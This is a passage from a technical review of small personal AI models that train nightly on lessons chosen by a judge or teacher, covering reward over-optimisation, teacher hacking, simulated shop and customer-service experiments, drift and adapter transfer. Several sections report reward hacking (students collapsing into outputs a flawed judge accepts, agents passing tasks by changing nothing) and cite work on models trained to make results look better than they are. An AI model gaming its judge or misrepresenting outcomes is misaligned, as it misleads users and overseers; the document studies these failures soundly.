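where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the judge. The reward peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best result is at d = 2, and at d = 4 the model is no better than when it started. For reinforcement learning, the formula is

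R = d(α − β log d)

which also rises and then falls, but less steeply. Larger judges and more labels raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the judges did little better than chance. One user would rarely supply that many, though a large general model used as a teacher doesn't have to learn how to judge from scratch.

Later work found the same problem in methods without a separate judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, which train directly on preferences. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. That is a bad sign for a small student, although it can't exploit length when its answer is a dimmer command.

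A more recent result relates the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that under simplified assumptions the achievable gain is at most about

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality between answers, K is the allowed KL divergence from the original model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Once K exceeds log(pM), moving further from the original model brings no more true gain and risks over-optimisation. If p is 1, going from 100 comparisons to 1,000 raises the best achievable gain by only 22%. In experiments with judges of 0.6 to 4 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons, the gain grew with the data about as predicted, even when added random noise changed a third of the labels.

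A student that trains every night can move further from its original weights with each round, but the safe distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels. After 100 nights, it has a hundred times as many labels as after the first, which adds only 4.6 to the natural logarithm. The theory covers optimisation against a fixed set of comparisons, so it doesn't give an exact limit for a student that gets new labels every day.

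Large general models have weaknesses of their own as judges. Gupta and Joshi describe models that approved a response that was only a colon. In one experiment, training against such a judge left 94% of the outputs as just the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Larger judges weren't reliably safer. These failures came from reinforcement learning with many attempts at each question, which exposes a judge's weak points much faster than 30 household requests a day would. But the nightly loop has no natural end, and at Kongsilp's limit of 40 training steps a night, a student would reach 1,000 steps in 25 nights.

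### Adapting without any training

A student can adapt to a judge without changing its weights. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026), an agent chose among 11 instructions for answering a question, such as "solve step by step" or "think outside the box". A judge compared each answer with one written under a fixed instruction. A win made the agent more likely to choose the same instruction again, and a loss made it less likely.

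Liu first trained the agent's style preferences on one kind of task, such as text questions, and then on another, such as questions about images. The coupling coefficient measures how far the final preferences differ from those of an agent trained only on the second kind:

γ = ‖w(A then B) − w(B only)‖ / ‖w(B only)‖

Each w is the list of weights on the 11 styles. A γ near zero means that the judge's influence on the first kind of task had no lasting effect. Liu counts 0.5 or more as substantial. Averaged over repeated runs, γ was between 1.06 and 1.18 in four of the eight conditions (for text followed by images) and between 0 and 0.19 in the other four.

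In May 2026, GPT-4o produced an average γ of 1.18 over eight runs, but in June the same procedure produced exactly zero in all eight. Liu attributes the change to an unannounced update of the model, which is possible. However, the agent picks its styles at random, so separate runs should differ at least slightly. Exact zeros look more like a technical fault, such as the judge's replies never reaching the agent. Later in June, Liu repeated the test through a different service and found strong coupling again.

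The update rule also exaggerates the judge's influence. A win raises a style's weight by 8% and a loss lowers it by 4%, so before the weights are rescaled, a style gains on average if it wins just over a third of its comparisons. Even a judge that decided at random made the agent concentrate on a few styles, with a score of 0.72 on Liu's index of concentration, compared with 1.46 for GPT-4o. With so few runs per condition, the study is weak evidence about any particular judge, but it illustrates how a rule that favors whatever has just won can make an agent keep using styles that first won by chance.

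### Training too often on the same labels

A student that only copies its teacher can still end up further from what the user wants. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) call this teacher hacking in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*. The student keeps getting closer to the teacher but moves away from the true target, because it also copies the teacher's flaws.

Their experiment used three language models. An oracle defined the correct behaviour, a teacher learned from the oracle's answers, and a smaller student learned from the teacher's full probabilities. One of the main tests was summarising news articles. The team could measure the student's distance to both the teacher and the oracle, whereas in real use only the distance to the teacher is known.

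When the student trained on a fixed set of teacher answers for up to 50 passes, it kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance to the oracle first shrank and then grew. This reversal didn't appear when either the teacher or the student wrote new answers for every pass, or when training stopped after one to three passes. When the same number of answers came from half or a fifth as many prompts, the student ended up further from the oracle, even though its distance to the teacher hardly changed. Generating more answers to each prompt helped.

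Stored labels suit a nightly loop because the teacher produces them only once. But *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) points out that reusing the same labels makes the teacher's quality matter more. Gao and colleagues had similarly found, when training their judges, that four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one, while four times as many comparisons gave substantially better results.

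Replay makes this kind of repetition likely when lessons are scarce. Suppose the student trains each night on its latest 45 lessons, about as many as Kongsilp's students kept. It would train on each lesson for two or three nights if it gained 20 lessons a day, but for about 22 nights if it gained only two, and any false accept would be repeated just as often. That is far more than the one to three passes that were safe in the experiments by Tiapkin and colleagues. But their students copied full probabilities for whole summaries, so the safe number could be quite different for short household commands.

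## A year of nightly learning in simulation

Most studies of self-training stop after a few rounds, too early to show what happens when a student trains on the same false accept for weeks. Kongsilp ran 127 simulations of up to a year, with 30 tasks a day and training every night. A night of shopping lessons took one to four minutes on a single 24 GB graphics card.

The large teacher, Qwen3-32B, only labelled reactions from other conversations in advance, to train a judge with 0.6 billion weights. The judge then chose the lessons, with its weights frozen. Because the teacher never read a student's log, the study is a better test of learning from users' reactions than of a large model that reads each day's log.

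### The shop and the judges

Most runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Kongsilp's version had 1,000 products and 6,910 requests, nearly all generated from product attributes. The student, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, had 15 steps to search, browse and buy. WebShop scores each purchase from 0 to 1 for how well it matches the request in type, attributes, options and price. A regular exam measured the student's average score, out of 100, on 50 tasks it never trained on.

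Kongsilp compared five judges.

| Judge | What it reads | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score | Any purchase that scores at least 0.5 |
| Fixed rule | The kind of reaction the simulation chose, so it can't misread the words | Praise |
| Student alone | Its own steps and what it bought | Attempts it considers good |
| Student with reaction | The same, plus the user's words | Attempts it considers good |
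| Frozen judge | The request and what the user said and did next, but not the attempt | Reactions it reads as approval |

When a judge rejected an attempt, the student tried the task once more with a hint. A successful retry became a lesson and also formed a pair with the failed attempt for preference training (DPO). The exception was students judged by the true outcome, who had no retries or DPO.

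### Learning to finish a purchase

When the true outcome was used as the judge, the students' scores rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. One student ran for a year and scored 61 on the last day. So nightly training doesn't have to degrade a small model, although a single run is thin evidence for the full year.

The students learned a simple skill, which was to buy something before running out of steps. Before training, they bought something in only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks they bought something in 99% of tasks, in three steps on average. The average score of a purchase went from 67 to 63, so they chose products no better than before. The judge may be part of the reason, because it accepted a half-right jacket as readily as a perfect one. The rise in exam score from about 13 (0.19 × 67) to about 62 (0.99 × 63) therefore came from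 buying more often. When a student collapsed in these runs, it had stopped buying.

There was also no personal taste to learn. The shop scores a purchase the same way for everyone, and in the more realistic runs the simulation drew a new personality, such as terse, picky or polite, before each reaction. The experiment shows whether a student can learn a skill and keep it, but not whether it can learn that one user likes the lights at 70%.

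### Students that judged themselves

Self-judging students did well for a week but then got worse. On day 7, those that saw only their own steps averaged 55, and those that also read the user's reaction averaged 45. By day 14 the averages had dropped to 27 and 23, and all nine students scored lower than they had on day 7. Students that never trained averaged 14. With four or five runs per judge, Kongsilp couldn't show that self-judging was better than no training.

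The decline persisted when five students that judged themselves using the user's reaction ran for a year. Their score peaked at 52 around day 6, was back at 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5, with three of the students at zero. Changing the adapter didn't help much. Kongsilp tried lowering the learning rate every four days, and adding a new adapter every two days while freezing the old ones, but scores fell between day 7 and day 14 in all the designs.

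Bad lessons are a plausible cause, since 17% to 47% of the attempts these students accepted were failures. But among the self-judging students, that share only weakly predicted which ones ended well.

DPO may also be to blame. Its reference was that morning's model instead of a fixed one, so each night the student could move a little further from the original model. Kongsilp didn't test a student that learned from true outcomes with retries, or one that judged itself without them, so the experiment can't separate the effects of poor judgement and DPO.

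### Polite reactions to failure

A frozen judge can still be wrong about people, even though training can't corrupt it. Kongsilp built three versions, each meant to fix a weakness in the previous one.

The first frozen judge learned from 39,775 reactions by real chatbot users, plus some silent or non-committal ones. Kongsilp took the labels from the *WildReward* dataset (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), for which a large model had classified users' follow-up messages. The labels counted thanks as full satisfaction, so the judge gave its top score to "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own". *Reading Between the Lines*, a 2025 study of programmers' prompts, uses a similar rule.

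The simulated user in its runs never said anything like that. It was silent a fifth of the time and otherwise used one fixed sentence for each outcome. Four of the five students scored 34 to 59 by day 14, with no more than seven lessons each. The fifth never received a lesson and scored 6. Students judged by the true outcome had about 250 to 270 lessons in the same period and scored 62. A few correct lessons were evidently enough to learn most of the purchase routine.

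For the second frozen judge, Qwen3-32B labelled about 115,000 reactions, including 4,728 difficult ones that it had written itself. Kongsilp set the confidence threshold so that the judge would read at most 3% of the teacher's rejections as approval. That limit didn't always hold on unfamiliar tasks, and when Kongsilp left booking and ordering out of the training data, the judge misread 8.1% of the rejections in those tasks as approval.

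The simulated user also became more realistic. If the student bought nothing, the user gave up half the time, repeated the request 30% of the time and otherwise said nothing. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the user's reactions, and some of the messages giving up were very polite. One user who had asked for loafers and got nothing wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" before leaving. The judge gave this the top score with a confidence of 0.92.

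Three of the five students collapsed after the first night and never recovered. Each had trained that night on one to three examples of politely giving up, and at least 96% of what they learned came from failed attempts. The other two students reached 55 and 57.

If a new student buys something in only 19% of its 30 tasks on the first day, about 24 attempts end without a purchase, and the user gives up on about 12 of them. At an error rate of 15.8%, the second frozen judge would wrongly accept about two of those 12. Once a student learns to buy, the user has little reason to give up. But if it learns not to buy, the user gives up about 15 times every day, and the judge keeps accepting some of those attempts, which reinforces the student's failure to buy.

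Failed attempts also had extra influence at first, because each step counted as a separate training example. An attempt without a purchase can run to 15 steps, while a successful one takes three or four. Kongsilp repeated the experiment, counting every lesson equally and waiting for five new lessons before training, but two of five students still collapsed.

The third frozen judge asks two questions. It first decides whether the reaction expresses a clear opinion of the result, and it gives a score only if the answer is yes. At its error rate of 1.0%, the chance of at least one false accept among 12 give-ups on the first day is

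1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

One of the five students was unlucky in this way and fell to zero after training on a single give-up. The other four scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored by students judged by the true outcome. The 1.0% probably makes this version look better than it is, because Kongsilp built it after seeing the second one fail, and its labelling guide includes an example almost identical to the loafers message.

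A larger model can still misread reactions. Kongsilp had Qwen3-32B write 6,506 reactions expressing particular attitudes, then interpret them. It mistook about half of the politely unhappy reactions for approval, as well as half of the sarcastic ones and 16% of those offering thanks for trying. Some of the reactions may have been too polite for anyone to interpret correctly, and Kongsilp didn't compare the model with human readers.

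Real users may be less polite than Kongsilp's simulated user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the same customers. They counted 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages as polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. Real users also seem to give much less praise. Kongsilp's simulated user praised or accepted 60% of perfect purchases. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages to chatbots, Peng and colleagues found that about 1% were positive about the previous answer, 17% were negative and 82% expressed no opinion. At 30 requests a day, 1% is about one clear approval every three days. A real household might therefore produce fewer polite give-ups but also far fewer lessons.

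### When lessons are scarce

Scarcity may have been a problem even with the simulated user. The scores of the four students that had done well with the third frozen judge fell from 36–44 on day 30 to 9–22 on day 60, when they were no better than self-judging students. Students judged by the true outcome stayed near 62.

Bad lessons are an unlikely explanation for this decline, because only 2% to 10% of the lessons were failed attempts. But the judge required clear approval, so it accepted only 10% to 13% of the good attempts. That left about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for students judged by the true outcome.

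Kongsilp leaves the cause of the decline open. With two new lessons a day, replay repeats each one for about three weeks, which may do harm, as in the teacher-hacking experiments. Kongsilp doubts that a shortage of lessons is the whole explanation, because students with the first frozen judge kept their gains on even fewer. But those runs ended on day 14, and the decline with the third judge began only after that. The DPO pairs could also have contributed. Kongsilp proposes limiting a true-outcome student to two lessons a day to see whether it declines too.

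### How much one bad night matters

Kongsilp pooled the 97 two-week shop runs in which the student learned at least once to see what predicts a good result. Students with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed.

That figure probably overstates how much damage bad lessons do. It includes 25 true-outcome students, all with no failed lessons and scores of 60 or more, and without them the correlation is −0.61. The correlation also partly reflects the reverse effect, because a student that has stopped buying can only produce failures, so a collapse itself raises the share of failed lessons.

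The first night gives cleaner evidence because all students started at about the same level. Of the 20 students with a frozen judge, seven trained on a failed attempt that night. Six of those seven collapsed, ending at 3 or below, and none of the other 13 did. If the six collapses had been distributed at random among the 20 students, all six would have been among those seven about once in 5,500 tries.

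These students had at most six lessons on the first night, so one failure could make up most of their training. The comparison isn't randomised, because at least five of the seven had the second frozen judge, but it is still better evidence of a causal link than the correlation is.

Small samples are a problem throughout the study. On day 14, students with the third frozen judge averaged 45 and those with the true outcome averaged 63. This difference is not statistically significant in one test (p = 0.19), because the one collapsed student makes the scores so variable. It is significant in a rank-based test (p = 0.01), because every student with the frozen judge scored below every student with the true outcome.

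### Customers who can't see the outcome

In the shop, the simulated user always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp's last experiment removed that advantage by using τ²-bench, in which the student is a customer-service agent that changes bookings, orders or phone plans under a written policy. A check of the final database determines whether the student succeeded, but the customer, played by Gemini 3 Flash, sees only the conversation.

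Student models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights practised on airline and retail tasks for 30 days. Their exams also covered telecom, which they never practised. There were no retries, so the results can't be due to DPO.

The third frozen judge read the customers' last messages, and 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. It usually interpreted the messages correctly, but the customers were sincerely thanking the agent without knowing that it had used the wrong payment method or broken a rule. The table gives the share of exam tasks completed on day 0 and day 30, averaged over three runs.

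| Student and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, true outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |
| 1.7 billion, frozen judge | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% |
| 0.6 billion, true outcome | 32% → 32% | 5% → 5% | 32% → 12% |
| 0.6 billion, frozen judge | 35% → 35% | 5% → 5% | 31% → 17% |

The larger students' scores across all exam tasks fell from 23% to 4% with the frozen judge and to 13% with the true outcome. Three runs each are too few to establish a difference between 4% and 13%, but the difference is clear on airline tasks, where the students scored 2% with the judge and 35% with the true outcome. Kongsilp ran no untrained students for comparison.

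The smaller students changed much less on the tasks they practised. Kongsilp attributes this to their learning from only about two conversations a day, but that can't be the whole reason, because the larger students learned from only 2.6 a day and collapsed.

Customers' reactions in the airline tasks were misleading. Before any training, the frozen judge approved 30% of the failed airline conversations and only 6% of the successful ones, probably because the right answer in many airline tasks is to refuse. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an agent that cancels a reservation against the policy, after which the conversation ends politely. A customer who is told that the policy forbids the cancellation has less reason to thank the agent.

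Real users show the same tendency. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that people often praised a chatbot for going along with an improper request. Peng and colleagues found that users also complained about correct refusals. They corrected 572 labels based on such complaints in a dataset of about 186,000. A judge trained with those corrections preferred the proper refusal in 90.4% of test cases, compared with 28.5% for a judge trained without them.

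Real customers may be no better than simulated ones at noticing hidden failures. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulated customers in the original τ-bench with people, those people thought that 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check had succeeded.

Some of those conversations may have succeeded, because the check makes mistakes. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Kongsilp used the benchmark's successor, on which Im and a second annotator labelled 120 conversations. When weighted to represent Im's full set, their labels suggest that the agent had handled the request correctly in about a quarter of the conversations that failed the check. If the check was equally unreliable for Kongsilp's lessons, the share of real failures would be nearer 60% than 80%, which is still a majority.

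A teacher that reads the whole log, including the agent's database changes, has more evidence than the customer's thanks. Im tested model judges with this information on 2,160 conversations. GPT-4.1-mini passed 92.3% of the conversations that failed the check. Among the 120 labelled conversations, 11 contained a database change that the agent shouldn't have made. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge, passed six of the 11. When given the policy document, it caught all 11 but failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people had found entirely correct.

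Theory also gives reason to expect problems here. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that, under certain conditions, training on ratings from people who see only part of what happened is guaranteed to produce a model that makes its results look better than they are or takes needless trouble to impress the rater. Kongsilp's students only imitated accepted attempts, which puts less pressure on the judge than optimising for its ratings would, but conversations that left the customer wrongly satisfied still became lessons.

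### Correct lessons that narrowed the student

Filtering by the true outcome admitted only successes, but the students under this filter also got worse overall. The larger ones gained seven points on airline tasks but lost five on retail and 22 on telecom. The exams were small, and Kongsilp treats changes of less than about ten points as noise, so telecom is the only clear change. Replacing the model that plays the customer can also shift scores. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), that alone moved an agent's success rate on retail tasks by up to nine points.

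Kongsilp suggests that the lessons were lopsided. About three quarters came from airline tasks, although retail had more than twice as many training tasks. When a judge accepts only successes, the student gets the most practice in what it already does well. For example, suppose a home assistant gets 15 lighting requests and 15 calendar requests, and correctly handles 90% of the lighting requests and 20% of the calendar requests. It will have about 13 or 14 lighting lessons and three calendar lessons. Every lesson is correct, but more than 80% of the training is about lights, which can make the student forget some of what it knew about calendars.

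The airline lessons may also have taught the students to leave the database alone, a narrower skill than customer service. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of airline tasks and 6% of retail tasks on the original τ-bench. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) counts 5 such tasks among the 115 in retail. The smaller students scored close to these rates, at about 35% on airline and 5% on retail, so many of their successes may have been conversations in which they changed nothing in the database.

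If so, a correct airline lesson often taught the student to leave things unchanged. Doing nothing is right when a customer asks for a forbidden refund, but it doesn't help with a retail order that needs 4 to 16 correct tool calls. All three larger students judged by the true outcome ended at 35% on airline (7 of 20 tasks), which fits this explanation. So does the stability of the smaller students, whose scores on the tasks they practised had little room to fall. The explanation is still a guess, because the do-nothing rates come from an older version of the benchmark. Counting the refusals among the accepted lessons would test it.

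Other self-training experiments have found a similar imbalance, although not with household assistants or single users. In a test of models that answer questions about images, *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) found that the easiest problems supplied 51.1% of the accepted answers. The hardest had almost disappeared, even though the original data was balanced. Collecting 16 answers per problem instead of 4 raised the test score by 3.89 points after the first round, but by the fifth round it was 0.39 points lower. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) reports a similar loss of hard cases in mathematics, and better results when the model made extra attempts at them. A home assistant can't easily do that, because it gets hard requests only when the user makes them.

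## How the user, the judge and the model drift apart

Drift is a growing gap between what the student does and what its user wants. It can appear within a few months even if every lesson the student learned was correct. It has four main sources: the user's wishes can change, the student can forget, the teacher can become outdated or be replaced by a different model, and the vendor can replace the student's base model. The user may notice only that the assistant makes more mistakes.

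Suppose a home assistant orders dinner most evenings, usually something with beef. One evening the user changes the order to a salad because they have become vegetarian. In another household, a user with the same tastes makes the same change because a guest doesn't eat meat. The two logs could be identical that night, but only the first household's model should learn from the change.

### Telling the sources apart

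A log shows that errors are increasing but often doesn't show the cause. To find it, the system can rerun old requests while changing one part of the loop at a time. This requires saved copies of earlier adapters and a fixed set of old attempts with the user's reactions to them.

| Source of drift | What the check shows | Dinner example |
|---|---|---|
| The user's wishes changed | Old and new versions of the student give the same answer, but the user now rejects it | Both versions order beef, which the user accepted in February and rejects in March |
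| The student forgot | An older version on the same base gets the request right, today's gets it wrong, and the user still wants the same thing | February's version leaves out the coriander that the user hates, and today's doesn't |
| The teacher changed or went out of date | A new teacher gives different verdicts on the same old attempts, or an old one keeps contradicting clear reactions | The teacher marks a vegetarian order as a mistake because its notes say that the user likes beef |
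| The base model changed | Errors jump on the day of the upgrade, and the old base with its old adapter doesn't make them | Dinner, lighting and alarms all get worse overnight |

Old adapters take little space. *SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) trains an adapter for each user that can be stored in about 6.2 MB, so a year of nightly copies of one user's adapter would fit in 2.3 GB.

The guest's salad matches none of the four rows, because nothing has changed. Only later evenings distinguish it from the vegetarian's. Suppose a meat-eater has a meatless dinner one evening in ten, a vegetarian has one every evening, and the initial chance that this user has just become vegetarian is 1%. One salad raises that chance to 9%, a second in a row raises it to 50%, and a third raises it to 91%. This calculation treats each evening as independent, so it would fail if a guest stayed for a week. Breakfasts and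 shopping lists would help, since a vegetarian changes those too, and asking the user could settle it on the first evening.

The checks identify which of the user, the judge and the model changed, but not why. For example, a user's wishes can shift because of what the assistant keeps offering.

### Forgetting and replay

A student forgets because all its lessons share the same weights. If tonight's lessons are all about dinner, training changes the adapter to make the right dinners more probable. Some of the weights it changes also store the preference for bright lights, and the loss doesn't measure damage to that preference. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how this forgetting accumulates with each new task. Freezing the base model doesn't prevent it, because successive updates to the same adapter still interfere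 with each other, as *LiT* (2026) points out.

Replay counters this by putting older lessons back into the loss. But if the student replays only its latest lessons, as Kongsilp's students did, a request that comes once a week may be missing from training on most nights. Sampling lessons across different kinds of request would protect it better.

Another option is to freeze old adapters and add a new one at each stage. Yoo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Continual Low-Rank Adapters for LLM-based Generative Recommender Systems*, using Amazon reviews of musical instruments and one model for thousands of users. When the data arrived in chronological order, adding up all the old adapters made recommendations 27% worse than updating a single adapter. When each stage had a different set of users, they were only 8% worse. Yoo and colleagues conclude that frozen adapters preserve outdated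 tastes along with useful ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because about 70% of the users in each later stage of the chronological data were new.

Their own method, PESO, keeps one adapter and penalises it for moving away from its previous state. In a simplified analysis, each direction in which the adapter can change ends up at

new value = s/(s + λ) · (best fit to the new data) + λ/(s + λ) · (previous value)

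where s measures how much the new data says about that direction and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a direction with s = 9 moves 90% of the way to the new data, and one with s = 0.1 moves 9%. After a month of vegetarian dinners, the food preference would move a long way and the lighting preference would stay almost where it was. PESO scored 2% to 7% higher than ordinary updating on three kinds of product.

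Yoo and colleagues also found that keeping the original learning rate for later updates was worse than not updating at all. The best rates were 5% to 10% of the original, in line with the new data being about a tenth as large as the first batch. One night's lessons are a much smaller fraction of a year's log, so nightly updates probably need a low learning rate too.

### Updating yesterday's adapter or starting again

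Each night, the system can continue training yesterday's adapter or train a new one from the base model on all the stored lessons. Continuing takes little compute and follows recent behaviour closely, but it also preserves traces of lessons that the system no longer stores, including bad ones. If the teacher later finds a false accept, deleting it from the log doesn't remove its effect on the adapter's weights.

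Retraining from the base removes the mistake, except from any later lessons in which the student had already repeated it. It also restores forgotten skills whose lessons are still in the store, and a better teacher can relabel old attempts first. But it requires a growing archive of the user's private behaviour and more training time as lessons accumulate. The iPhone takes nine minutes to train on a day's 30 lessons, so retraining on every lesson so far would fill an eight-hour night after about eight weeks and take 54 hours after a year.

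Retraining also gives old preferences too much weight. After 300 dinners with meat and 30 without, only one dinner lesson in 11 is vegetarian, so a student trained equally on all of them would go back to ordering beef. Each stored lesson therefore needs a date, and the system needs a rule for retiring lessons that no longer apply. A reasonable compromise would be to update the adapter nightly and retrain it every month or two on a cleaned-up selection of lessons, but none of these studies tests that.

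### Training only on surprising records

Kim and Kim try to limit forgetting and noise by training on less data. They used the real histories of 100 researchers and 100 Amazon reviewers, divided each history into five periods, and trained one adapter per person on a model with four billion weights. The model had to write an abstract from a paper's title and keywords, or a review from a product description and a short summary. They scored the results with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with what the person wrote.

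For each new record, SPRInG calculates

S = −log(p_adapted / p_base) + log p_base

Here p_adapted is the probability that the user's current model gives to the person's text, and p_base is the probability under the base model alone. The first term favours records that the adapter predicts badly, and the second is meant to exclude gibberish. The adapter then trains only on the 30% of records with the highest scores.

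Suppose the base model gives both salad and beef a probability of 0.2, while the adapter gives salad 0.05 and beef 0.6. The salad scores −0.2 and the beef −2.7, so the salad is more likely to be used for training. The score is the same whether the salad was for a vegetarian or a guest. The second term also lowers the scores of unusual tastes. A sardine and banana pizza with a probability of 0.001 under both models scores −6.9, even though the adapter has learned nothing about it yet.

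The table compares ways of choosing the training records, with no past records in the prompt.

| Records used for training | Abstracts | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.301 | 0.302 |
| All | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| Lowest-scoring 30% | 0.284 | 0.309 |
| Random 30% | 0.312 | 0.312 |
| Highest-scoring 30% | 0.324 | 0.313 |

On abstracts, training on a random 30% of the records scored 0.312, so half of the improvement over training on everything came from using fewer records. Surprise may not explain the other half either, because Kim and Kim got 0.323 when they ranked records by p_base alone, ignoring the adapter. On reviews, selection made almost no difference.

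The complete SPRInG system scored 0.350 on abstracts and 0.326 on reviews, against 0.337 and 0.312 for CAMA, a method that replays old examples in training. SPRInG also has what Kim and Kim call a replay buffer, which holds up to 50 records that the adapter still predicts badly, but the adapter never trains on them. Instead, the system looks up relevant records when writing an answer and averages the probabilities it gets with and without them. Most of SPRInG's advantage came from this retrieval. On abstracts, its adapter alone scored lower than CAMA, so the results support replay and retrieval at least as much as learning from surprises.

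Repeated training can also make an adapter worse. The score on abstracts of an adapter trained in sequence on the growing history fell from 0.319 in the first update period to 0.282 in the fourth, below the untrained model's 0.298. An adapter trained only on the current period's records stayed near 0.32. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of outdated records from that of too much training.

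To test sudden change, Kim and Kim replaced a researcher's records with a stranger's for two periods and then switched back. ROUGE-1 stayed within 0.007 of the run without a swap. They take this as evidence of robustness, but it could also mean that the score depends little on whose records the system has, in which case much of what the system learned was how to write abstracts in general.

### How weak evidence wears down a correct belief

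A student that learns mainly from surprises may hear too little about what it already gets right. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, analyse a related problem in assistants that keep an explicit profile of the user. They track the logarithm of the odds between the correct belief and a wrong one:

M_T = M₀ + Σ g_t · X_t

X_t is the evidence from conversation turn t, positive if it supports the correct belief, and g_t is how far the assistant lets that evidence change the profile. If g is always 1, misleading evidence appears with probability ρ, and it has an average strength of γ, then after T turns the expected value of M is at most

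M₀ − ρ · γ · T

Suppose the assistant starts with a 95% probability that the user prefers beef to salad, so M₀ is log 19, or about 2.9. If one dinner in five is a salad for a guest, and each salad counts 0.5 against beef, M falls by an average of 0.1 per dinner. After 30 dinners the probability is down to about 50%, although the user's taste hasn't changed.

This bound leaves out evidence for the correct belief. If each of the other four dinners counted 0.125 in favour of beef, the erosion would stop. The danger is therefore greatest in a loop that records corrections and ignores silence, or that selects surprising records and drops routine ones, because it records every salad but few of the steaks.

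Setting g to zero prevents erosion, but the assistant then never updates, and the vegetarian keeps getting beef. CORE, a method proposed by Zhang and colleagues, chooses whether to accept new evidence, defer a decision on it or ignore it. In their tests, an explicit and lasting change took effect at once, a tentative one took effect after confirmation, and an exception for a single task did not change the profile. Without these choices, the rate of unjustified changes rose from 11.3% to 22.9%.

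The test conversations were artificial and averaged 13 turns, which is short compared with months of dinner orders. CORE also keeps no lasting record of deferred evidence. It would easily handle a user who says "I've stopped eating meat", but it might have trouble with one who never mentions it and just keeps changing the order. A nightly teacher could do better by rereading several weeks of the log.

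### When the judge goes out of date

A judge can become less accurate without changing if the attempts it reads no longer resemble those it learned from. Singh, Xu and colleagues trained judges with 8 and 24 billion weights to pick the correct answer from a pair (*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, ICLR 2026). Some judges trained on answers from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and others on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%.

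On mathematics, after training on the older models' answers, all nine combinations of judge and training method were less accurate on the newer models' answers than on the older ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the newer answers improved accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Eight of the nine judges trained on the newer answers did better on those than on the older ones, so the newer answers weren't simply harder to judge.

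Continuing to train an old judge on newer answers worked nearly as well as training a new judge on them. For two of the three models tested, a new judge was at most 0.7 points better on the newer answers, and for the third it was 3.3 points better. Judges were up to 10.2 points less accurate on unfamiliar questions than on questions they had seen in training.

In a nightly loop, the student may become the newer, stronger model. A small judge trained on its early attempts could have trouble spotting its later, more convincing mistakes. Singh and colleagues tested only questions with a right answer, so they didn't measure how quickly a judge of personal taste would become less accurate. A large general teacher isn't trained on a fixed set of the student's attempts, but its provider can replace it without notice, and the household may find out only by running old attempts through it again.

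### Moving to a new base model

An adapter usually can't be reused when the base weights it modifies are replaced. Qwen3.5-2B, which replaced Qwen3-1.7B, has 24 layers instead of 28, a different type of attention in most layers, and a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens instead of about 152,000. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *Heirloom* that copying an adapter can fail even when it still fits the new model. After an update that changed only the weights of a four-billion-weight model, the copied adapter was 7.2 points less accurate and got wrong 23% of the questions previously answered correctly.

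Heirloom transfers the student's behaviour instead of its weights. The phone runs the old student on stored requests and records its probability for each possible answer. It then removes the old model from memory, loads the new one with a general adapter from the vendor, and trains that adapter to match the recorded probabilities. This requires no labels from the user, and only one model has to fit in memory at a time.

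The main test used the film-tagging histories of 19 people, with 15 possible tags. The table gives accuracy on films that the personal adapters hadn't trained on.

| Model after the upgrade | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old student, for comparison | 54.3% | 58.9% | 57.0% |
| New base with the vendor's adapter | 38.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
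| Heirloom with stored requests | 56.2% | 59.5% | 56.7% |
| Retraining on the user's labels | 56.7% | 61.2% | 57.2% |

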